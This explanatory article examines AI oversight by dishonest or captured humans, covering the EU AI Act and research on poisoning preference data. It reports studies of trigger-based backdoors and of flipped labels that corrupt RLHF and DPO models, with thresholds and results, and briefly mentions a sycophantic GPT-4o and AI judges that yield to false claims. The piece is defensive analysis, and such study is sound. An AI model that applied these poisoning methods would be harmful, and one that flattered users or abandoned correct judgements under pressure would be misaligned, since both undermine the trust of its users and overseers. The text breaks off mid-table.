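# Human oversight of AI when the overseers are dishonest or captured

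## What human oversight of AI assumes about the people who do it

Human oversight of AI means that at least one person supervises an AI system, usually with the authority to change what the system does or undo its decisions. Laws and ethical guidelines prescribe it for uses of AI that can do serious harm, and developers rely on human judgement when they train and test their models. Most research is about whether overseers can notice errors, understand the system and act in time. A smaller body of work is about what happens when overseers are capable but dishonest, or work for an institution that does not want them to do the job.

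A university might use an AI tool to rank applicants and require a member of the admissions staff to approve or overwrite each ranking. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, imagine a racist in that job who deliberately overwrites the ranking whenever people of colour come out well. The harm in this case comes from the person meant to be the safeguard, even though nothing is wrong with the tool.

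The decision depends on the honesty of other people besides the reviewer. If the tool learned from people's judgements of what makes a good application, those people shaped the ranking before the reviewer saw it. An engineer at the supplier may have had the access needed to alter the model. The supplier told the university how accurate the tool is and for which groups. The university chose the reviewer, sets the workload and decides what happens to complaints. If an auditor examined the supplier, somebody chose and paid that auditor. A public authority is supposed to supervise all of them.

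Human-in-the-loop oversight here means any arrangement in which training, approving, correcting or stopping an AI system requires a person's judgement. The overseer is the person or body whose judgement the arrangement relies on, such as a rater, reviewer, auditor, board or regulator. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system, in this case the university, and it often employs the overseers. An insider is someone who uses authorised access against its purpose. Regulatory capture is when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates at the public's expense. People also use "captured" more loosely to describe any overseer that has come to serve the party it oversees.

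### Four conditions and what breaks them

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they derive four conditions that a person must meet to do that reliably.

- **Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference. A factory robot may need a stop button; for the admissions tool it may be enough that the reviewer can disregard the output and report problems to the supplier. A broken button, or an office in which nobody acts on the reviewer's objections, offers only what the paper calls "pseudo-options".
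- **Epistemic access** is sufficient knowledge of the situation, above all of the risk and of an action that would reduce it. The knowledge need not be perfect.
- **Self-control** is the ability to choose any of the available actions and follow through. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions** means that the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to the other interests at stake.

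An overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold to a degree that suits the context, which the paper deliberately leaves vague. The first three conditions make up the paper's definition of moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. The requirement about intentions is needed to exclude someone like a bribed reviewer, who can stop the system, understands it and acts freely, and so is fully responsible for the outcome but worthless as a safeguard.

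Different kinds of corruption undermine different conditions for oversight. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a threat analysis led by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, places bribery under fitting intentions, because private gain replaces the overseer's original goal. It places coercion under self-control, because someone else now determines what the overseer does. A threatened reviewer may still want to do the job properly. When an operator hires a hostile reviewer, the reviewer's intentions are wrong from the first day, so there is no honest period to compare later decisions with.

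Capture is harder to classify. Ditz and colleagues' diagram places a "superior", such as the operator's management, above the overseers in authority. If that superior loses interest in reducing the risk, overseers who all still want to do the work properly may lose causal power, because their objections have no effect, or epistemic access, because they no longer receive the relevant reports. The superior's intentions are then at fault, so testing the overseers would not reveal the problem. Overseers in that position may also stop seeing the outcome as theirs. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

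### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These are either safety-relevant products and components covered by the product laws listed in Annex I, or systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The European Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025).

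Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The system must enable them to understand its capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, override it and halt it. The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer (the operator in the sense above), must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The same article leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources for the purpose.

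Competence and training support epistemic access, and authority provides causal power. Neither article requires an overseer to be loyal to the people the system affects, independent of the operator, or free of conflicts of interest. A university could give the reviewer's job to someone whose promotion depends on approving rankings quickly and still satisfy the wording. Sterz and colleagues, who compared their four conditions with the Act shortly before its adoption, concluded that fitting intentions had "little direct equivalent" in a text concerned with actions. They added that the Act's heavy penalties give a strong incentive to comply. That is true of the companies and authorities the penalties target, but the penalties affect a bribed employee only through the employer.

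One rule in Article 14 would hinder a single corrupt overseer. Where a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. These two people must have competence, training and authority, but again there is no requirement that they be independent, so both may report to the same manager. The rule does not apply to police, migration, border and asylum uses where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in those settings can deprive someone of their liberty.

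Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a provider may assess its own Annex III system as posing no significant risk, and so take it out of the high-risk category without prior review by any authority. Whether the law requires human oversight can then depend on the honesty of the company selling the system.

Guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, does mention motive. A heading in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) states that the operator, its word for the person overseeing, "should have fitting intentions", and the report treats it as a myth that operators always act with the right intentions. The law firm Fox Rothschild, in *12 myths about automated decision making systems per the EDPS* (2025), summarises the remedies as clear roles, strong training and inclusive design. A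 checklist from the EDPS (2026) also ties good oversight to organisational practices, training and technical safeguards. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* goes further and argues that organisational measures and impact assessments should include criteria for the moral character of those who intervene. It is not obvious how an employer would test for moral character.

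The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, on the ground that technical standards and national authorities were late. It did not change the wording of either article. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and later copies of the same unchanged model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amending law also softened the general duty on staff knowledge, so that companies must now support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

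### Honest failure and ill will

The Act does name one failure of honest overseers, automation bias, which is the tendency to over-rely on the output of an automated system. Psychologists have documented it for decades in aviation and other fields. Laux and Ruschemeier note that it is the only psychological bias the Act mentions, and list tiredness, workload, task complexity, poor interfaces and lack of training among its causes. The bias grows as the system gets better. Sterz and colleagues observe that when a system is nearly always right, it is rational to attend to something else, and a long spell without bad consequences can turn this into what psychologists call "learned carelessness". People also make the opposite error, called "algorithm aversion", in which they trust an algorithm less than a human adviser even when the algorithm is more accurate.

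Plausible remedies include having overseers practise on examples of system errors, form their own view of a case before they see the system's output, and work at a pace that leaves time to think. Sterz and colleagues report inconsistent results for training and for displays of the system's confidence, but all these measures have a chance of working because the overseer wants to catch mistakes.

The same help makes it easier for a racist reviewer to discriminate. A clear explanation of why the tool favoured a candidate shows the reviewer which candidates to mark down. An easy override makes the work quicker, and good training teaches the reviewer what an ordinary correction looks like and so how to imitate one. By definition, knowledge and power make overseers more effective at whatever they are trying to do, but it would take experiments to measure how large the effect is.

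Human oversight can fail because reviewers have mixed motives, not only because they are tired or malicious. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must ensure that an AI hiring tool treats candidates fairly and must also invite only the best candidates. When fairness seems to require inviting candidates with apparently weaker scores, the two duties conflict, and the manager's intentions may shift without any wish to do harm. Giving the two duties to different people would help. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work also makes fitting intentions more likely, but it acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests or ill intentions.

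The two sorts of failure can look identical from outside. Laux and Ruschemeier give a hiring example. A provider announces that its tool will select candidates from minority groups at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is unfair by the provider's own standard. An overseer may still judge the process fair, and might be right, since one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal. But an overseer who did not want women in the job, or one who never examined the process, could reach the same verdict and give the same reason.

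A single decision will therefore rarely prove anything. Laux and Ruschemeier make this point about automation bias, and they expect courts to rely on expert witnesses and on records such as the time stamps of decisions. The point applies at least as strongly to a dishonest overseer who is careful to keep up appearances. Record-keeping can also leave gaps. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who must file a report after every override may let an output stand when they believe they would have no good explanation for overriding it. The same rule helps a reviewer who has been bribed to approve outputs, because approvals need no explanation. The Act obliges deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as those logs are under their control, but this safeguard depends on the deployer's honesty because the deployer holds the evidence.

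### How human ratings train a model

People also oversee AI systems before anyone uses them, by supplying the judgements from which a model learns how to behave. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three stages.

First, a rater reads a request and two answers that a model has written to it, and marks the better one. Many thousands of such choices make up the preference data. Next, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives every answer a score, r, and in the usual version the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

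P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In the last stage, the main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer's training procedure shifts the main model towards high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the main model on the comparisons directly.

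A single click by a rater has very little effect, but the reward model extends the pattern in the clicks to millions of answers that no rater will read. The preference data record only the choice, so a careful judgement, a random click by someone in a hurry and a choice that a third party paid for all look the same. The oversight duties in Article 14 do not cover these raters, since they concern the period when a system is in use.

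The rater is the first in a chain of people who can each correct or undermine the work of others. The reviewer comes next, and approves or blocks what the finished model does. An insider at the developer can change the model without the rater or the reviewer knowing. The company that employs the insider decides what outsiders may see, and an auditor has to judge the company from that. A regulator sets the rules for companies and auditors. The company's leaders direct it, and a board, a trust or a member of staff willing to speak out may or may not be able to restrain them.

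## What dishonest raters do to a model trained on human feedback

A dishonest rater can do little more than click on the wrong answer, so the damage depends on how training turns clicks into scores. The formula that links the gap between two scores to the chance that a rater prefers answer A is called the Bradley–Terry model and dates from 1952. It also works in reverse, so that the share P of raters who choose A determines the gap, r(A) − r(B), that the reward model learns:

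gap = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose honest raters prefer response A to response B 80% of the time. A reward model trained on their labels learns to score A higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If 10% of the labels instead come from people who always choose B, A's share falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, and its lead shrinks by about a third, to ln(0.72/0.28) = 0.94. The model scores B higher once the dishonest share, d, exceeds 37.5%, because (1 − d) × 0.8 is then less than 0.5.

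Only the labels on this kind of question count, so the conspiracy would not need to include more than a third of all raters. If such questions make up 1% of the data, the dishonest labels are 0.375% of the total, or 375 in a set of 100,000.

That small number understates how much rating a dishonest group must do when the developer assigns questions at random. Each group's share of the labels is then the same on every topic, so a group that wants 37.5% of the labels on one topic must do 37.5% of all the rating, even if it is honest about everything else. The attack takes only a small share of all the rating when dishonest raters can write or choose their own questions, or when one small supplier rates a whole specialised topic.

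The example is also simplified, because real reward models are rarely trained on several votes on the same pair of answers and instead generalise across similar comparisons. It takes experiments to find out how far the effects of a given number of bad labels will spread.

### Hidden behaviour behind a trigger

Many of those experiments concern backdoors, meaning behaviour that appears only when a request contains a certain word or phrase, called the trigger. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, corrupted part of a public set of safety comparisons from the AI company Anthropic so that the harmful answer was labelled as preferred when a secret trigger word was present. With 0.5% of the labels corrupted (212 comparisons), the reward model's accuracy at scoring the safer answer higher fell from about 75% to 44% when the trigger was present.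 Without the trigger, accuracy stayed near 75% even with 10% of the labels corrupted, so an ordinary test would have missed the backdoor.

The main model was harder to corrupt. Versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) kept behaving safely until about 5% of the labels were bad. When the last stage of training ran twice over the data, or when the bad labels all concerned one harmful topic, 3% was enough to corrupt them. Rando and Tramèr thought 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. They suggested that a method that tolerates honest disagreement among raters also tolerates some dishonesty. They also assumed that nobody checked the labels, which makes an attack easier.

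Other early studies aimed at milder effects. Wang and colleagues' *RLHFPoison* (2023) flipped labels to make a model's answers noticeably longer while it otherwise behaved normally, according to a summary in Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine's *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025). Baumgärtner and colleagues' *Best-of-Venom* (2024) changed the sentiment a model expressed about chosen entities.

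These studies covered few models, and models differ greatly in how susceptible they are. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22, with up to 32 billion parameters. In one set of trials, the researchers altered 3% of the comparisons so that a trigger would make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. Averaged over the four targets, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by less than one percentage point in the most resistant model and by more than 80 in the most susceptible. Larger models were more vulnerable in one family and less so in another, so size gave no reliable protection. Without the trigger, most models stayed within 2% of their normal behaviour. The researchers also rewrote the preferred answers, which a rater who only chooses between answers cannot do, so these figures describe a corrupt supplier of data better than a corrupt rater.

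A second set of trials swapped the better and worse answers in 5% of the comparisons. The trigger then cut helpfulness scores by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, but honesty scores by no more than 12. The damage also spread to triggers absent from the training data. When the corrupted comparisons were marked with the years 2024 and 2025, the helpfulness score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model also fell from about 63 to about 30 on requests marked 2026 and 2027.

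Fu and colleagues concluded that even a small amount of bad data can change behaviour dramatically, but their own measurements are less alarming when the share of altered data is very small. The rate of mentions grew exponentially with that share, so an attacker who altered a fifth as much data would get far less than a fifth of the effect. For the same Llama 3 model, their fitted curve has Tesla mentioned in about 0.25% of answers when 1% of the data is altered, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%.

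Later work examined feedback from the public instead of paid raters. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who can only type requests into a chatbot and vote its answers up or down. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples of feedback, including 200 malicious votes supporting a false claim about an invented animal. In a multiple-choice test, the model chose that claim 5% of the time before the attack and 51% to 65% of the time after it, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed.

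Multiple-choice tests overstate the attack's effect, however. When Hillel and colleagues asked what the animal was without offering choices, the model gave its original answer. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them malicious, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. Votes for insecure code had a much stronger effect. After the standard 200 bad examples, the model wrote the insecure version in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback can strengthen a model's existing behavior more easily than it can override the model's knowledge. If so, dishonest raters are more dangerous when they reinforce bad habits than when they try to teach false facts.

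*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) similarly found that models trained with 10% of the comparisons corrupted came to favour the corrupted choices in the training pairs, but that this preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote. The models still expressed unprompted negative views of AI more often. Their scores on the ordinary benchmark improved, so a developer watching those scores would have thought the training had gone well.

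### Scattered errors and aimed ones

A careless rater does a different kind of harm from a dishonest one. If a share e of all labels flips at random, A's share in the example above becomes 0.8 − 0.6e. This stays above half until e reaches 50%, so random errors below that level shrink the gap without reversing the order. At 22%, the gap has halved to ln 2.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on Anthropic's comparisons and randomly flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels. The average gap in score between better and worse answers halved with 16% of labels flipped for the small model and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy, which measures only whether the better answer scores higher, fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% flipped.

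Wu then used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. This helped less as corruption rose, and at 50% corruption it was no better than picking at random. Yet the corrupted models' scores for their own picks kept rising as the number of answers grew. A developer could detect corruption as low as 10% by comparing several trained models statistically, or could check one model against another known to be clean, but Wu notes that developers do not normally have these models.

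Concentrated errors can do far more damage than the same number spread out. When Wu flipped 30% of the labels, concentrating the flips on particular comparisons, the small model reversed either 23% or 40% of its preferences, depending on which comparisons were affected. With random flips, it took a rate of 50% to reverse 44% of the model's preferences.

The clearest comparison comes from *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons with some labels flipped, either at random or to damage safety. The scores below are for the 1-billion-parameter model on a standard test, where higher is better.

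| Labels flipped | Safety, random flips | Safety, aimed flips | Chat, random flips | Chat, aimed flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| 0.5% | 93.2 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 89.1 |
| 1% | 91.9 | 79.7 | 89.9 | 89.1 |
| 2.5% | 92.0 | 78.1 | 88.3 | 87.7 |
| 5% | 92.8 | 71.8 | 84.1 | 91.3 |

About 500 targeted label flips lowered the model's safety score by nine points, while ten times as many random flips did not lower it. The results were similar for a 3-billion-parameter model. Shi and colleagues chose which labels to flip with full access to the data and to a trained reward model, which no rater on a crowdwork platform would have, so their figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

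Whether a test reveals the damage depends on what it covers. A developer who measured only chat quality would have missed the damage from the aimed flips, but the safety test would have shown the drop. A backdoor is harder to find, because even a safety test won't reveal it unless the tester happens to use the trigger.

### How many bad labels an attack needs

Estimates also differ because researchers train their models in different ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model, so it lacks the extra stage at which Rando and Tramèr's backdoor weakened. Pathmanathan and colleagues' *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2024) reported that corrupting as little as 0.5% of the comparisons could subvert a model trained with DPO. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) compared several methods that train directly on comparisons. DPO and a related method called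 SimPO lost performance fastest as the share of flipped labels rose, while methods designed to be robust to such errors held up better.

Other results suggest the opposite. Hillel and colleagues got their main results with a method that learns from single up or down votes. When they repeated the attack with DPO, the model chose the false claim on only 11% of multiple-choice questions, down from over 50%. They call the two effects comparable, which is hard to reconcile with that drop. Fu and colleagues tried DPO and four related methods on one Llama 2 model and found average losses of 23 to 30 points. DPO did worst, but the choice of model made much more difference in their other trials than the choice of method did here.

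A separate reward model can make matters worse. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *The Alignment Illusion* that training image-generating models against a corrupted reward model amplified a small bias, because the same wrong scores rewarded the same behaviour in every round. Rando and Tramèr had seen the effect of corrupted ratings fade at this stage. The methods can't be ranked by safety in general, and a lot seems to depend on how much the attacker wants to change the model's behaviour.

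Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, made distance the centre of a mathematical analysis. They asked how many comparisons an attacker must add to a dataset for training to end close to a chosen target behaviour. Their attacker knows everything about the training, and their models are much simpler than a real chatbot. For DPO they proved a minimum, which in slightly simplified form is

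N ≥ (λ / 0.28) × (D − t)² − n

Here N is the number of added comparisons, and D is the distance between the starting model and the target, measured in the model's parameters. The largest miss the attacker will tolerate is t, λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps training near the starting point, and n is the number of comparisons already in the dataset. If n is zero, moving the model twice as far takes roughly four times as many added comparisons.

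This minimum is less reassuring for large datasets, because the formula subtracts n and the result falls below zero, where it rules nothing out. Nika and colleagues also proved upper limits that grow in proportion to n, but an upper limit shows only that a given number of bad comparisons is enough, and fewer might do. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) describe the result as showing that an attacker needs a number proportional to the original dataset, but an upper limit cannot establish that. Their own analysis, which covers flipped labels rather than added ones, does give a minimum, and it rises the more strongly the honest data pull away from the target.

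Nika and colleagues' comparison of DPO with reward-model training may explain some of the conflicting experiments. They found that the further the target is from the starting model, the more DPO tends to stay near that model compared with reward-model training. DPO could therefore be less resistant to small changes and more resistant to large ones, though nobody has tested this directly on large models.

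One experiment suggests adding honest data may not help much. Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 malicious examples of false financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, and the model chose the false version 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. They suspect the ordinary examples were too unrelated to the target to cancel out the malicious ones. The same is true in the Bradley–Terry example, where honest labels on other topics do not raise A's share on this one. A company with millions of comparisons may still have only a few hundred on a rare but dangerous subject.

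### Who supplies the ratings

Hillel and colleagues report that developers collect feedback from paid raters and ordinary users, and periodically update their models with it. Fu and colleagues add that some comparisons come from other companies' AI models, and that a model's owner usually lacks a full record of how its preference data was produced. Training on human preferences is also spreading to image generators. Duan and colleagues surveyed 14 of them and found no report of it before May 2025, but every model with a public technical report since August 2025 had used it.

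Users can attack the model most easily because they need no job or contract. They also write their own requests, so they can concentrate on one topic, which makes an attack easier. Developers may filter users' votes, but Hillel and colleagues could not test the private safeguards of commercial systems. Paid raters sometimes choose their own requests too. In the Anthropic data that Rando and Tramèr used, the same person chose each request and ranked the two answers. Rando and Tramèr point out that giving these jobs to different people could make the process more robust.

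Crowdwork platforms vet raters by mixing in questions with known answers and keeping a trust score for each person, as Duan and colleagues describe. This should catch people who click at random, but it is much weaker against someone who is dishonest about only one topic. If that topic makes up 1% of the questions, such a rater will fail about one check in a hundred. Honest people do far worse than that where opinions differ. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels on Anthropic's comparisons only 56% of the time. A platform that excluded everyone who sometimes disagreed would therefore lose nearly all its honest raters too.

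Vetting raters also does nothing about a dishonest person who supplies the material they rate. Duan and colleagues tested contributors who could submit pairs of images but had no control over the labels. The images looked normal, so honest raters could be expected to choose the intended one for innocent reasons. When these pairs made up 2% of the data, the reward models preferred pictures with the attacker's chosen feature, such as baldness in pictures of chief executives, in 88% to 100% of test cases. The attack works only if the contributor can reach the annotation workforce. Duan and colleagues call this access "a stated premise of our threat model, not a verifiable fact".

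Honest raters also tend to miss changes to their own recorded choices. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of answers and then justify their choices, but in 200 cases showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it. They missed 91% of the swaps, and many defended the answer they had just rejected. So if someone altered the labels after collection, asking the raters to review their recorded choices would probably expose very little of the tampering.

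Some developers now use AI models instead of people as judges. An AI judge cannot take a bribe, but someone still chooses it and writes its instructions, and it can be easy to sway. Wu tested fifteen AI judges, all older than today's leading models, by calmly telling them they had preferred the answer they actually rejected. Nine almost always corrected this false claim, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. Under open social pressure, the typical judge abandoned its real choice 91% of the time. Developers generally do not publish how much of their feedback comes from AI, so it is hard to say how far the risk has moved from raters to the people who run the judges.

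Researchers staged all the attacks described here, mostly on small models whose weights are public. The absence of real cases is weak evidence that raters do not attempt such attacks, since the usual tests would have missed many of them. The known failures of real feedback were accidents. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 disclosure that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, or too eager to please, as a sign of what can go wrong when models learn from users. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used public set of comparisons. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the error only months after release, when they inspected the data by hand.

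## Combining ratings so that dishonest ones count for less

Developers can limit the damage from dishonest raters by changing how they combine ratings. Suppose five raters each score how cautious an assistant should be, with positive numbers for more caution and negative numbers for less. Four honest raters give 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1, and a dishonest one gives −10. The mean is −1.16, so one rater has reversed what the other four agree on. The median, the middle score when the five are sorted, is 1.0.

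A liar who answered −1,000 would lower the mean to −199.16 but leave the median at 1.0. As long as fewer than half the raters are dishonest, the median always lies between the lowest and highest honest scores. A dishonest majority can control the median. For example, if three of the five raters answer −10, the median is −10. Each account also gets its own score, so someone who can open several accounts gets several scores.

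The median also removes a motive to exaggerate. Suppose the fifth rater thinks the right score is 0.5. Under the mean, an honest report gives a result of 0.94, while a report of −1.7 gives 0.5. Under the median, both reports give 1.0, and a report above 1.0 would only move the result further from 0.5.

Raters usually choose between two answers instead of giving scores, so a developer has to infer each person's score from their choices. In the Bradley–Terry model, more consistent choices imply a stronger preference. A rater with a score of 1.0 picks the more cautious answer about 73% of the time when the two differ by one unit of caution. A rater can therefore exaggerate their preference by choosing the same way every time. The developer also needs a record of who made each choice, which is lost when labels are pooled anonymously.

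### Raters who want to steer the model

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study raters who each want the finished model to suit them. An answer has d known features, such as caution or brevity. Each rater gives every feature a weight and values an answer by the weighted sum of its features. Raters can choose between answers truthfully or as if their weights were different.

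A training method is strategyproof if no rater can expect a better result by choosing according to false weights than by choosing truthfully, whatever the other raters do. If a rater can gain at most ε by lying, the method is ε-strategyproof.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that existing methods fail this test, including one that picks the answer with the highest total value to all raters. Suppose one rater cares only about the first of two features and another only about the second. Answer A has half a unit of each feature, and answer B has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. A is worth 1 in total and B 0.75, so the method picks A, which is worth 0.5 to the first rater. If the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature as much as the other rater likes it, their stated preferences on that feature cancel out. The method then picks B, which is worth 0.75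 to the first rater.

One liar can do far more damage than this. In another of their examples, all the raters but one value a feature such as accuracy, and the last has a slight interest in jokes. They are rating two answers, an accurate one and an inaccurate one with a trace of humour and many bullet points. Nobody cares about bullet points, but if the last rater claims to care about them as strongly as the method allows, the method picks the inaccurate answer. Total welfare falls from nearly the maximum to nearly zero, and the liar gains almost nothing. The lie only works if the honest raters' preferences are so mild that one rater claiming the strongest preference allowed outweighs them all.

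### Why a perfect rule is impossible

Requiring strategyproofness can also reduce average welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method loses at least (k − 1)/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case. With five raters, this means the method achieves at most a fifth of the best possible welfare in some cases.

The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about elections. If a voting rule is strategyproof and at least three candidates can win, the rule must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their first choice.

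Any election can be turned into a training problem by treating each candidate as an answer and each voter as a rater who values their first choice at 1, their second at just under 1 and the rest at almost 0. The answer the training method picks is then the winner of the election. If raters cannot gain by lying, neither can voters, so the theorem applies. Such a method must either always follow one fixed rater or can only ever pick from the same one or two answers.

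Both do badly in some cases. Suppose the dictator's first choice is everyone else's last, and the dictator's second choice is everyone else's first. The dictator's first choice gives a total welfare of about 1, while the second would have given almost k. A method limited to two answers can do even worse, because the raters may all dislike both. Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't avoid the problem, because if every rater has a different favourite but they all share the same second choice, that shared choice nearly always loses, even though it would have suited everyone.

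### A median for preference data

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this worst case by restricting the problem. Their five-step algorithm is called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's recorded choices most probable.

1. Compute this estimate separately for each rater.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a region that very probably contains the weights the rater was acting on. More comparisons make the region smaller.
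3. Take one point from each rater's region and find the median weight for each feature. Repeating this for every combination of points gives a set of possible medians.
4. Judge each way the model could behave by its value under the least favourable median in that set.
5. Choose the behaviour that does best on this pessimistic measure.

If the developer knew every rater's reported weights exactly, lying would never pay. Estimation errors can push a median across zero and so leave a small incentive to lie, which the first bound limits:

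gain from lying ≤ c × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of comparisons per rater, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and c is a constant the paper doesn't specify. κ measures how poorly a rater's comparisons cover everything the model might do. Quadrupling the number of comparisons roughly halves the possible gain.

The second bound limits the loss of welfare, compared with the best possible model, when raters are truthful or follow a strategy that is never worse for them than any other:

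loss ≤ c × √(d × log(k/δ) / k) + c × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

κ* is like κ but concerns only the best model's behaviour, taken for the rater whose data cover it worst. The first term falls as raters join. The second falls as each rater does more comparisons, but it rises with the number of raters. Ignoring the logarithms, doubling the raters means that each needs four times as many comparisons to keep the second term steady, so the total amount of rating goes up eightfold.

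Both bounds assume that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the developer knows the relevant features. They also assume that the AI model can change each feature without affecting the others, which lets the algorithm settle each feature separately. But real features are often linked. A model that refuses dangerous requests more often will probably refuse harmless ones more often too, and a rater might then gain by lying about one feature to influence another.

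Strategyproofness covers only raters acting alone, so it does not rule out deals between them. Two raters could each report against a mild preference of their own to help the other with a strong one, and both could be better off. The definition also assumes that raters lie only to get a model they like. Someone bribed to click on certain answers has a different motive, and the median only limits that person's influence on the result.

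### Does ordinary training reward lying?

Raters who understand how a developer will combine their answers can have reason to misreport them, according to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026). In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) find an exception. When a developer trains a model on an anonymous pool of labels, the model's average effect on people's welfare is the same as if the model picked a rater at random for each question and followed that rater's choice. If raters always choose the answer they prefer, they cannot gain by choosing the other one, so ordinary training is strategyproof.

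However, real raters sometimes waver, and someone who would honestly choose answer A 60% of the time can gain influence by choosing it every time. The result also requires the training questions to resemble those the model will face in use, and preferences to be weighted sums of known features, as in Kleine Buening and colleagues' analysis.

Under the same assumption about preferences, Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that two other kinds of rule are strategyproof. One settles each question by a vote in which extra support never hurts an answer. The other picks a rater at random, and a developer can build this random choice into a single model. More rules are possible here because the preferences are more restricted than those in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. In the worst case, a random choice can still lose almost all the available welfare.

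### Methods that assume some labels are false

Other researchers assume nothing about what dishonest raters want, only that at most a certain number of labels are false. They try to keep the result of training close to what honest data would have produced. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) does this for DPO, which trains the main model directly on comparisons.

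Their defence is possible because, in a simple class of models, a developer can calculate how far a flipped label would push training without knowing whether anyone has flipped it. The push is proportional to the distance between the two answers' features. If the developer believes that at most K labels are false, the defence removes the K comparisons that could do the most harm. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight.

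Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the resulting model can be from one trained with ordinary DPO on clean data. One part of the limit accounts for honest information lost in the trimming, and another for false labels that survive it. The limit holds whichever labels are flipped, up to K of them, provided training stays within a bounded region. The guarantee no longer applies if more than K labels are flipped, but setting K too high makes the developer discard good data unnecessarily.

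They tested the defence on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, with 30% of the labels flipped in each attack. The table shows how much each model's preferences among 100 possible answers differed from those of a model trained on clean data, where 0 means no difference. "Penalty" means an extra penalty for moving away from the starting model. The developer knows K in every column, including those where K is zero.

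| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Flips with the largest push | Flips aimed at a chosen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
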